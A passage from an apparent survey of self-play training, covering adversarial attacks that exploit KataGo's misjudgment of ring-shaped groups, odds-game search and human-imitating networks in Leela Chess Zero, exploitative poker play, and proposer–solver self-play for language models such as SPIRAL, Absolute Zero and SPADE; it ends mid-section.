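The attacker is a bad Go player. It loses to amateurs, and giving it more than 600 visits doesn't help it and may even hurt. The results therefore form a cycle, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur, and amateurs beat the attacker. (The spinning-top hypothesis suggests that cycles should be uncommon at KataGo's level.)

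Elo ratings can't represent this result. Winning 97.3% of games corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so a rating based on the match with KataGo would make the attacker, a weak player, the best in the world by a wide margin.

An Elo rating reflects a player's average results against the opponents it happens to meet, whereas exploitability depends on its results against the opponent best able to beat it. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, an attacker that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits averages 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95. Perfect players who alternated colours would average 0, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95, and it may be higher, since a better attacker could exist. The maximum is 1, the exploitability of a beginner who loses every game to a good player, so by this measure one of the strongest Go programs ever made is hardly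 better than a beginner.

With ten million visits, the same calculation gives at least 0.44. Search makes KataGo less exploitable, but KataGo was already superhuman with far less of it.

### Other programs, and a person without a computer

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but its search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it often predicted the other programs' moves wrongly. A player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against either program.

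People adapted the attack better than the attacking program did. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the program's games and then, playing without computer help on a public server, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that had no connection to the research team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including the Chinese programs FineArt and Golaxy.

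AlphaZero seems to have had weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a private reproduction of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of its games when the program didn't search and 65% when it had 800 visits. The problem also occurs outside Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes an automated search that placed the ball in different parts of a simulated football pitch and found many situations that a leading football program handled badly.

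### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

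Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly:

1. **Training on attack positions.** They attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much of this training.
2. **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo. The defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.
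3. **A different network.** KataGo's network is convolutional, and Wu had suggested that its focus on neighbouring points might lead it to learn a local test of whether a group is safe, one that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer instead.

All three failed against new attackers:

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's |
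|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
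| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(KataGo needs only about 64 visits to be superhuman. The last column includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.)

The first defence was designed to stop the original attacker, which never beat the defended KataGo. But retraining the attacker with 8% of the defender's computation raised its win rate to 92%. The win rates in the table are lower because KataGo was searching more.

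The gift attack relies on Go's ban on repeating an earlier position of the whole board, rather than on rings. KataGo gives away two stones in a place where it would need to take one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, Wu reports that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the repetition rule is in force. The rule almost never matters, so the network hasn't learned when it does. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search can correct it more easily than a mistake about a ring.

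In the second defence, each new version of KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, and it still beat the earlier attackers. The new attacker in the table had never played any of the intermediate versions, yet it found a ring attack that worked. But it was almost useless once KataGo had 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds gave some protection. They also made KataGo weaker at ordinary play, since the original network won 66% of its games against the final defender.

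This procedure resembles AlphaStar's league with a single exploiter, except that each attacker continued from the previous one instead of starting afresh. All nine attackers targeted rings of stones, and a human player would barely notice the differences between them. The defender therefore practised against nine versions of the same attack, so this was a weak test of what training against varied opponents could do.

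The transformer result is less one-sided than it looks. Tseng and colleagues trained the program for the equivalent of 563 days on one graphics processor, a small fraction of KataGo's training, and it reached roughly the level of top human players. The attacker had more than four times as much training in total, although retraining it for this opponent took less than training the transformer did. The original attacker's results are more telling, because it had never played a transformer and still won 2.5% of its games against this one.

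Combining the two designs may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers cut the success rate of the ring attack from about 70% to 24%. But that figure comes from a fixed set of 24 attack games, and every defence handles fixed attacks well.

### Does playing a single opponent cause the weakness?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that plays only against an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may explore too little. It can settle on a method for judging groups that works in games between the two copies but fails badly on groups that form a ring.

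This could happen because KataGo trains against a copy of itself. If it wrongly rates a ring as safe, so does the copy. Neither side then tries to surround the ring, so no result ever corrects the error. An outside opponent that tried the attack, even by accident, would win and keep using it. Wang and colleagues make the related point that self-play probably removes the weaknesses that are easy to stumble on and leaves the ones that are not.

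The best evidence for the hypothesis is that so many programs share the fault. Different teams built them, but most use convolutional networks and AlphaZero-style training. (The makers of FineArt and Golaxy haven't published their code, so this is a guess for those two.) The transformer experiment makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause, which leaves the training. Wu's observation that rings are rare in self-play also fits the hypothesis.

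But nobody has trained the same Go program with the same amount of computation against a varied group of opponents, and then trained an attacker against the resulting program. That experiment would settle the question. Tseng and colleagues list methods that might do better, including PSRO and the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, but they did not test them on Go.

Another possible explanation is that neural networks in general are bad at learning this sort of pattern. The failed defences support this. If KataGo's only problem were that it had never encountered rings, training on them should have fixed it, but it has now trained on a great many and attackers still find new ones that it misjudges. Wu, in his comment on the study, lists some of the ways rings can differ, such as their size, their eyes, the liberties on each side, and whether the stones inside can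 live. These combine into an enormous number of cases. A person usually grasps the idea from a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every combination.

The failure may have two separate causes. Self-play hardly ever produced rings of stones, and the network generalized poorly from the few in its training data. More varied opponents would help with the first but not necessarily with the second.

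### How much the weakness matters

The objection that no normal opponent has the attacker's advantages applies to how the attack was found, but not to how people use it. Finding it took the equivalent of about 2,200 days, or six years, of work on one graphics processor, against an opponent that stayed the same throughout and whose network the attacker could run at will. To use it, a human expert needed only the game records, and his opponent's network was on someone else's computer.

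The results at 65,536 visits show that more search and more defensive training make KataGo harder to attack. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that enough defensive training would eventually make it impractical to exploit. Search alone is less promising, because the original attacker still won most of its games against KataGo at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

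The strongest reply is that ordinary opponents don't find these lines of play. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either weakness before their work. KataGo's Elo rating was a good guide to its results against those players. Competition against equals produced a program that is extremely hard to beat by playing good Go but has little protection against an opponent looking for its particular mistakes.

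KataGo has improved a lot since these studies. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that it now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but that the weakness is "still unsolved" as a research problem. KataGo's training page lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and by August the project had also released transformer networks, which make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. None of this shows how the new networks would do against a newly trained attacker. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's ratings don't measure this either, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which may all share the same blind spots.

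In July 2026, KataGo played a match against the best human player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, who began each game with two extra stones. Shin won two games to one. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the deciding game as a calm contest for territory, which fit Shin's plan to avoid fighting. KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds, and the two stones gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the game. Still, most people in the Go world had expected him to lose the match, because KataGo had decisively beaten other professionals at the same handicap.

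## Playing a much weaker opponent at a handicap

The 99% estimate of Shin's chances assumes that both sides will play equally well from the start, which nobody expected. This was what chess players call an *odds game*, in which the stronger side starts with a handicap, such as a missing piece. The handicap can make the result as uncertain as that of a game between equals, but the weaker player still makes many more mistakes. A program trained only against itself has never played an opponent so much weaker than itself.

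### Why a lost position needs a different search

AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent will reply as well as AlphaZero would. This works between equals, but in an odds game it hides which moves a much weaker opponent is more likely to answer badly.

The game with counters shows why. With three counters left, the player to move loses against correct play, so a perfect search gives both moves the same value, −1. But if you take two, your opponent must take the last counter and wins. If you take one, your opponent has to take both remaining counters to win, and an opponent who moves at random will fail to do so half the time.

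A chess program that starts without its queen faces the same problem on a larger scale. If it assumes perfect replies, every first move loses and has a value close to −1. Small errors in the network's estimates can then determine which move it plays. For example, exchanging pieces may barely change the program's estimated value, but it leaves a human opponent with fewer chances to make mistakes.

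A second problem is that AlphaZero trains on equal games. Both copies start with the same pieces, so the network rarely encounters a position missing only one side's queen. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the project's ordinary networks played worse and worse as the developers removed more pieces. Missing bishops caused the most trouble, because the network played as if they were still there and neglected the pawns that their absence weakened.

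### A search that expects mistakes

Joshi changed the search so that the opponent stays fallible. He calls the method *search-contempt*, after "contempt", the chess programmers' word for a setting that treats the opponent as weaker. He compared it with ordinary search at queen odds, against one fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
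|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, looking further ahead first helped and then hurt. Search-contempt kept improving. It works like this:

1. On its own turns, the program searches exactly as AlphaZero does.
2. On the opponent's turns, it also starts that way, but only for a small, fixed number of visits to each position.
3. It then records what share of those visits each reply received.
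4. On every later visit to that position, it picks the opponent's reply at random in those proportions, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

Suppose the program, a queen down, can either defend or set a trap. Defending is worth −0.7 whatever the opponent does. After the trap, the obvious reply is a mistake that leaves the program at +0.5, and the correct reply leaves it at −0.9. Of the first ten visits, six go to the mistake and four to the correct reply.

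Search-contempt keeps those proportions, so it values the trap at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.9), or −0.06, and sets it. An ordinary search soon finds the correct reply and gives it most of the visits. If that share reaches 95%, the trap's value falls to about −0.83, and the program defends instead. With a shorter search, it might have set the trap because it had not yet found the correct reply. This fits the middle column of the table, since more search finds better traps at first and later finds the correct replies to them.

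A test against a single opponent could overstate the benefit of the method, but Joshi reports that it also added about 150 Elo points to Leela's odds programs in online games against people.

The same assumption can lead to mistakes in an even position. In one of Joshi's examples, from an ordinary game with a limit of five visits, the program pushed a pawn because the resulting position looked level. A deeper search evaluates that position at −0.82, so the push was a blunder against an opponent who could find the refutation.

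Joshi thinks games with such blunders could be useful for training because they contain many misjudged positions. He set search-contempt and the usual search with randomly varied moves to produce equally varied results in self-play, and search-contempt then scored 60% against the other in 100 ordinary games. He suggests that training on games full of misjudged positions would take less compute and might make programs harder to attack, but he did not train a program to find out.

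### Training against imitations of people

Leela Chess Zero's developers began with a simpler adjustment, a Contempt setting that recalculates the chances of a win, draw and loss for an assumed rating gap. *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* gives the example of a setting of 100 for a game between players rated 2800 and 2700. The developers used the feature to launch a knight-odds program on the website Lichess, and *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* lists a setting of 450 for the early odds programs.

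This was not enough against a strong grandmaster. In March 2024 David Navara beat the knight-odds program by six wins to two, with two draws.

The developers then trained networks for odds games. In the forum discussion *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, says that training starts from a strong Leela network and uses between 100,000 and 500,000 new games, whereas starting from scratch would take millions. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of these games, explains that one side plays a piece down against a network that imitates people, and the two never swap colours. The odds network therefore learns how to play one colour with a missing piece and how people play the other colour. During a game, its search can look for moves that a person is likely to answer badly.

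The network learned to play the stronger side only as White, so the developers had to write a version of the program that swaps the colours when it plays Black.

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the specialised network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an early, unofficial match at knight odds, with 15 minutes for the game plus 10 seconds per move. The best earlier result at that speed was by another program, Komodo Dragon, which had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters.

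*Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports a closer comparison. In December 2024 the new network played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, and won six games, drew seven and lost one. These are single matches against two different people, but the change from two wins and six losses against Navara is hard to explain by luck alone.

Mcgowan says the combination of odds network and search-contempt still has a flaw. A low limit on the opponent's visits leads to blunders, so the developers now divide the search between the ordinary method and the frozen proportions. Given enough time, this mixture also finds the answers to its own tricks and stops playing them. One idea, which he took from the attacks on KataGo, is to have the human-like network run a separate search on the opponent's turns, without access to everything the main search has found. Those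 attacks also relied on predicting the opponent's actual replies.

### Results against people

By 2025 the knight-odds program was beating the best players in the world at fast chess. In the discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman reports that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second, lost to it by 8.5 to 0.5. Benjamin, a former US champion, won the slow match named in the thread's title. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman) describe two of the program's matches with Hikaru Nakamura.

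| Opponent | Handicap | Opponent's time | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8, 1, 0 |
| Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 13, 2, 1 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7, 5, 2 |
| Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1, 5, 2 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

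Nakamura's single win at knight odds was a good result compared with earlier ones. Players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without winning any.

The Jerusalem players, who met in November 2025, were much weaker than Nakamura, with an average rating of 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts the program's *performance rating*, the rating its score implies, at 2321. The program played blitz, with up to twelve games at once. No one beat it at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with more than 90%.

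In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could win a series of 30 fast games at queen-for-knight odds, in which Leela starts without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters, the rank below grandmaster. At first each player had three minutes for the whole game, but Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, the only challenger to score at least even, eventually won the prize 20 to 14 after a losing first day.

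The program had no network trained for this handicap, so it used one trained for rook odds, and its skill carried over to the different imbalance. It often steered the game toward blocked positions, where a large advantage in pieces is hard to use, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

Whittington (2026), who has written chess programs since 1980, objected in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* that very fast games prove nothing because anyone can make a simple blunder. Kaufman agreed that the program's rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games. The rook-odds results support this. The program's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters, but only 2321 in Jerusalem. Kaufman also thinks the young Jerusalem players were better than their official ratings, which would make the true gap somewhat smaller.

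He estimates that, with hours to think, an international master rated about 2400 would score evenly at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds. So a fair game still requires a large handicap, but the most spectacular results are due in large part to fast time controls.

### Unequal search in KataGo

David Wu has tried to prepare KataGo for weaker opponents without using human games. In some of its self-play games, one side searches up to eight times as much as the other, and each side receives this difference as an input. The stronger side learns to choose positions in which a player with less search is likely to go wrong, while the weaker side learns to keep the position simple, as Shin planned to do by avoiding fights. Wu also starts some games with handicap stones, and adjusts the compensation points in some games to make them fair.

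Because one network plays both sides, the stronger side can't rely on a particular trick. If a trick works too well, the weaker side learns it too and avoids it. The network is left with a general preference for positions that shallow search handles badly. Wu finds it interesting that weaker human players also tend to make mistakes in these positions.

Wu still considers the effect minor, and says that KataGo plays too "honestly" in handicap games. A copy with an eighth of the search is weaker, but it still makes KataGo's kind of mistakes, so training against it reveals little about what people find difficult. Wu believes that top amateurs and professionals do better than KataGo when they give more than six stones to players weaker by more than that many ranks, even though KataGo beats them in ordinary games. This is his impression from watching games, not a finding from hard data.

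He recommends that anyone who wants a better handicap player start by modelling human play from the millions of games available online. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports that KataGo now has a network that imitates people and can blend it into its search.

Models of this kind are far from complete, especially for strong players. Maia-3, the most accurate predictor of human chess moves, correctly predicted 60.1% of moves in blitz games by people rated above 3000 on Lichess. Carlson raised this to 66.1% by adding a small network that also receives Stockfish's scores for the sixteen moves Maia-3 ranks as most likely. The scores helped most when Maia-3's first choice was a move that lost to a tactic and the player had avoided that move. Strong players calculate, so a good model of them has to calculate too. Mcgowan's idea of a separate search for the opponent rests on the same reasoning.

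### Playing safely and playing to exploit

A player who wants to beat a weak opponent by as much as possible may have to give up the guarantee that comes with an equilibrium strategy. *Exploitative play* departs from equilibrium to take advantage of a particular opponent's mistakes.

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, choosing all three moves equally often, which is the equilibrium, averages zero against this opponent, as it does against everyone. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the player who always plays paper loses every round. A cautious player could use paper in a fifth of the rounds and the equilibrium mixture in the rest. That would gain an average of 0.05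 per round against the original opponent, and lose an average of at most 0.2 per round against any opponent.

Exploiting a weaker opponent can also carry no risk. In the counter game, taking one from three risks nothing because the position is already lost. Chess at queen odds is similar at the start, but a trap becomes riskier as the program recovers. Leela's developers have therefore made the odds search cover more positions once the game is no longer objectively lost.

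In games with hidden information, even perfect equilibrium play involves risks that a weak opponent can benefit from by accident. In Fog of War chess, for example, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game at a superhuman level. Before each move, Obscuro samples some of the positions the opponent might have, computes an approximate equilibrium for them, and sometimes chooses at random among up to three moves. It beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4.

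Zhang and Sandholm point out that an exact equilibrium player would occasionally lose to someone moving at random, because it sometimes leaves its king open to an early queen attack that it can't see coming, which a random player might make by chance. Obscuro won 1,000 games in a row against a random opponent, so the risk is tiny in practice. Obscuro does not model its opponents, but Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a model of how people play could help it choose which hidden positions to consider.

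Poker experiments measure more directly what equilibrium play gives up. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a program against strong versions of itself, older versions, and a set of deliberately flawed players, some too aggressive and some too cautious. The program also reads a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. They compared it with an earlier design trained only against a league of its own best versions. In Leduc, a small form of poker, the new program won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand from the flawed players, and the older design won about 0.5. In Kuhn poker, which is simpler, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03.

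The program uses the record of past hands to identify the opponent's weakness. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record from the trained program, its winnings fell by about half. With the record, the program also exploited flawed players it had never faced, and it did not start losing to players using an equilibrium strategy.

Programs can therefore learn to play weaker opponents, but to do it well they need information about the mistakes those opponents make. The poker program gets this information from earlier hands, and Leela's odds networks get it from programs that imitate people.

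Neither model allows for changes in how the opponent plays. The flawed poker players followed fixed rules throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how the program would do against someone who noticed the exploitation and adapted. Leela's odds networks represent people in general and don't adjust to the person they are playing. Their settings are meant for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so the program often allows an early draw by repetition when it is losing, even against weaker players it would probably have beaten.

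## Self-play for language models

The rules of chess help a program learn by playing against itself because every game has an indisputable result, the program can play as many games as it needs, and both sides start with the same pieces. Most of the tasks people give language models have none of these advantages. No rule decides which of two essays is better, somebody has to write each new exam question and its answer, and a question doesn't get harder as the model improves.

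Researchers have tried two ways around the problem. Some have language models play simple games against themselves, then test whether the models have also become better at maths and other subjects. Others choose a field where a computer can check the answers, and have a *proposer* set problems that a *solver* tries to answer. One model often plays both roles.

In both designs, the model has already learned to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, a stage called *pretraining*. So unlike AlphaZero, these systems don't start from nothing. Researchers call a model with no training beyond this stage a *base model*.

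### Playing games to get better at reasoning

An early example is *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024). A model first learned by imitation to play the word game Adversarial Taboo. It then played both attacker and defender, and trained on selected winning games. Its scores on reasoning tests rose over three rounds of self-play and training.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. One network played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The only reward was the result of the game. The researchers then gave the models eight tests of maths, science and general reasoning that were not part of the training.

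As a control, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores as percentages, and the number before the B in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
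| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play gave the best average every time. But for the two Qwen base models, imitation produced more than half as large a gain without any competition during training. The gains were also small for the last two models, which had already received further training.

Training on Kuhn poker alone brought the smallest model to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games did. Kuhn poker has only three cards and very little strategy to discover, so most of the gain probably came from practice at reasoning step by step rather than from learning about poker.

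Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training against a random player collapsed. Training against one of two existing language models, Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped at first and then levelled off. The win rates show how different the contests were:

| Training step | Wins against Gemini, when training against it | Wins against its own version from 16 steps earlier, in self-play |
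|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The researchers interpret the model's rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model had found weaknesses to exploit and stopped learning. But ordinary learning also raises the win rate, so the model's smaller gains on the reasoning tests are better evidence.

Even odds can't explain the whole difference. At a 0% win rate, p(1 − p) is zero, so the model could learn little from playing Gemini at the start. But p(1 − p) is 0.234 at both 37.5% and 62.5%, close to its maximum of 0.25, so from the middle of training onwards Gemini was nearly as even a match as a copy of the model would have been. The levelling off fits the autocurriculum argument better, because a fixed opponent stops creating new problems.

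Self-play also failed in a way that board-game programs can't. Without a separate average result for each role (the correction for one-sided games described earlier), the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

### More games, and a larger teacher

If three games help, more might help further. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write new games. One model designs the rules, and another writes code to fill the gaps in a template. The template's fixed code assigns the rewards and controls what each player can see, so a badly written game can't result in both players winning.

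A model from a different family then writes its own version of the game from the same rules, without seeing the first version. The system plays both versions from the same random starting points and discards the game if their results ever differ. This produced 26 new games, which the researchers expanded by varying the rules, board sizes and notation.

Training had two stages. The model first imitated the moves and reasoning of Qwen3-32B, a larger model, as it played these games against itself. Then it trained by self-play. These are the average scores on 13 reasoning tests:

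| Starting model | Before | After imitating the larger model | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement, and self-play adds between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The choice of games mattered less than having a teacher. The smallest model reached 60.6 after imitating the same teacher on SPIRAL's three games, and 60.8 after imitating it on ordinary maths and logic problems. When it copied the teacher's moves in the new games without the reasoning, it fell to 28.8, far below where it had started.

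The outcome of self-play also depended on how results were averaged. SPIRAL's method keeps a separate average for every version of every game, and with it two of the four models ended slightly worse than they had been after imitation. Li and colleagues got the gains in the table by also using results from similar games to estimate each player's expected result.

### A proposer and a solver

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced the game with short computer programs. The proposer writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. Hiding one of the three parts makes a problem. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one, with input 3 and output 7. The solver may have to:

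- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that gives 7;
- write the program, given a description and pairs such as 1 → 3 and 2 → 5.

The computer can check every answer, so nobody has to write a solution. Before a problem enters training, the system checks that the program runs, avoids risky operations and gives the same output when run twice. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

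The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if p is 0 or 1, and 1 − p otherwise

A problem that the solver always or never solves pays nothing. Among the rest, the hardest pay most. A system called R-Zero uses a different rule, which *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) writes out:

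reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

With eight attempts at each problem, the two rules compare like this:

| Attempts that succeed | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's rule creates an even match between the proposer and the solver. Suppose the proposer has found a kind of problem that the solver gets right half the time. As the solver improves, its success rate p rises to 0.8 and the proposer's reward drops from 1 to 0.4, so the proposer can get a higher reward by posing harder problems. A chess program gets this adjustment automatically by playing a copy of itself, but R-Zero has to measure the difficulty of every problem by having the solver try it several times.

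R-Zero also has no computer to check the answers. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and p is the share of attempts that give that answer. A badly worded question with two plausible answers can therefore earn the full reward, even if both answers are wrong. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* similarly argues that the rule measures only how confused the solver is.

Targeting a 50% success rate may matter less than the theory suggests. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's original rule with one of this kind, and accuracy fell by 2%.

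Absolute Zero's results depend a lot on the starting model. The table gives the average of its coding and maths scores, next to the best model that other teams had trained from the same starting point on problems chosen by people:

| Starting model | Before | Best with human-chosen problems | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
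| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize the score of 50.4, which beat every earlier model of that size in their comparison. They reached it by starting with a model that was already good at code. Human-chosen problems worked slightly better from the other two starting points. Larger models gained more. The 3-billion-parameter coding model rose from 35.0 to 40.7, and the 14-billion-parameter one rose from 40.1 to 53.3.

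When the researchers trained only the solver, Qwen2.5-7B's score still rose to 45.4, which was four fifths of the gain from training both the proposer and the solver. This suggests that a proposer that learns to find the solver's weak points is useful but not essential.

### Designing whole environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its proposer, called the designer, writes complete environments instead of single problems. Each environment is a program that tracks a situation, responds to the solver's actions over several turns and determines when the solver has succeeded.

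The designer also writes a hint, such as the key idea behind a solution, and the solver plays the environment with and without it. The designer's reward includes the difference between the solver's two average scores. This difference is small for environments that the solver has mastered and for impossible ones, because the hint doesn't help with either. A win rate alone can't distinguish an impossible environment from a hard one that the solver hasn't solved yet.

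However, the difference between the solver's scores with and without the hint works poorly on its own. It is largest when the solver always succeeds with the hint and never without it, which leaves no unaided successes to learn from. The difference therefore gets only 40% of the weight, and the other 60% goes to a reward that is highest when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time without the hint.

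The main experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on puzzle-like games that it wrote for itself. The table gives its average on eight tests of maths, science, coding and puzzles, together with what happened when the researchers changed or removed parts of the system:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Environments the model wrote in advance | 51.4 |
| Environments that people built | 53.0 |
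| Environments that GPT-5.5 wrote in advance | 53.0 |
| SPADE without outside documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without a memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE without memory or designer training | 40.5 |
| SPADE in full | 58.3 |

The human-built collection also adjusts its difficulty to the learner, so matching difficulty can't explain all of SPADE's 5.3-point lead over it. With smaller models, the lead was only 1.6 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.7 at 8 billion.

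The last three rows show the effect of training the designer. Without memory, the model scored 53.2 with a trained designer and 40.5 with an untrained one, which is well below its score before training. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered Absolute Zero's score by only 1.4 points. The effect may be larger here because a whole environment can go wrong in many more ways than a five-line program. But each row is a single configuration, and the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on these same tests, which inflates all the scores.

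SPADE's scores rose by between 5.8 and 18.3 points on four sets of puzzles much like the ones the designer writes, but by only 1.3 and 0.9 points on two maths competitions.

The designer also only partly succeeded in matching environments to the solver's ability. Late in training, about a third of the slots for new environments held one that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time. The other slots held environments that were too easy or too hard, or were empty because the designer had not produced a valid program.

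SPADE also relied on human writing during training. The designer received a fresh passage each time from a collection of 15,000 maths and science documents. Without these passages, the designer once produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching for information, describes earlier proposer–solver methods as limited by what the model already knows, and uses retrieved documents to build and check its problems.

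### When training collapses

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of these failures by changing one part of a proposer–solver system at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran properly and gave the same output twice, as in Absolute Zero. In others, almost anything could enter the training data.

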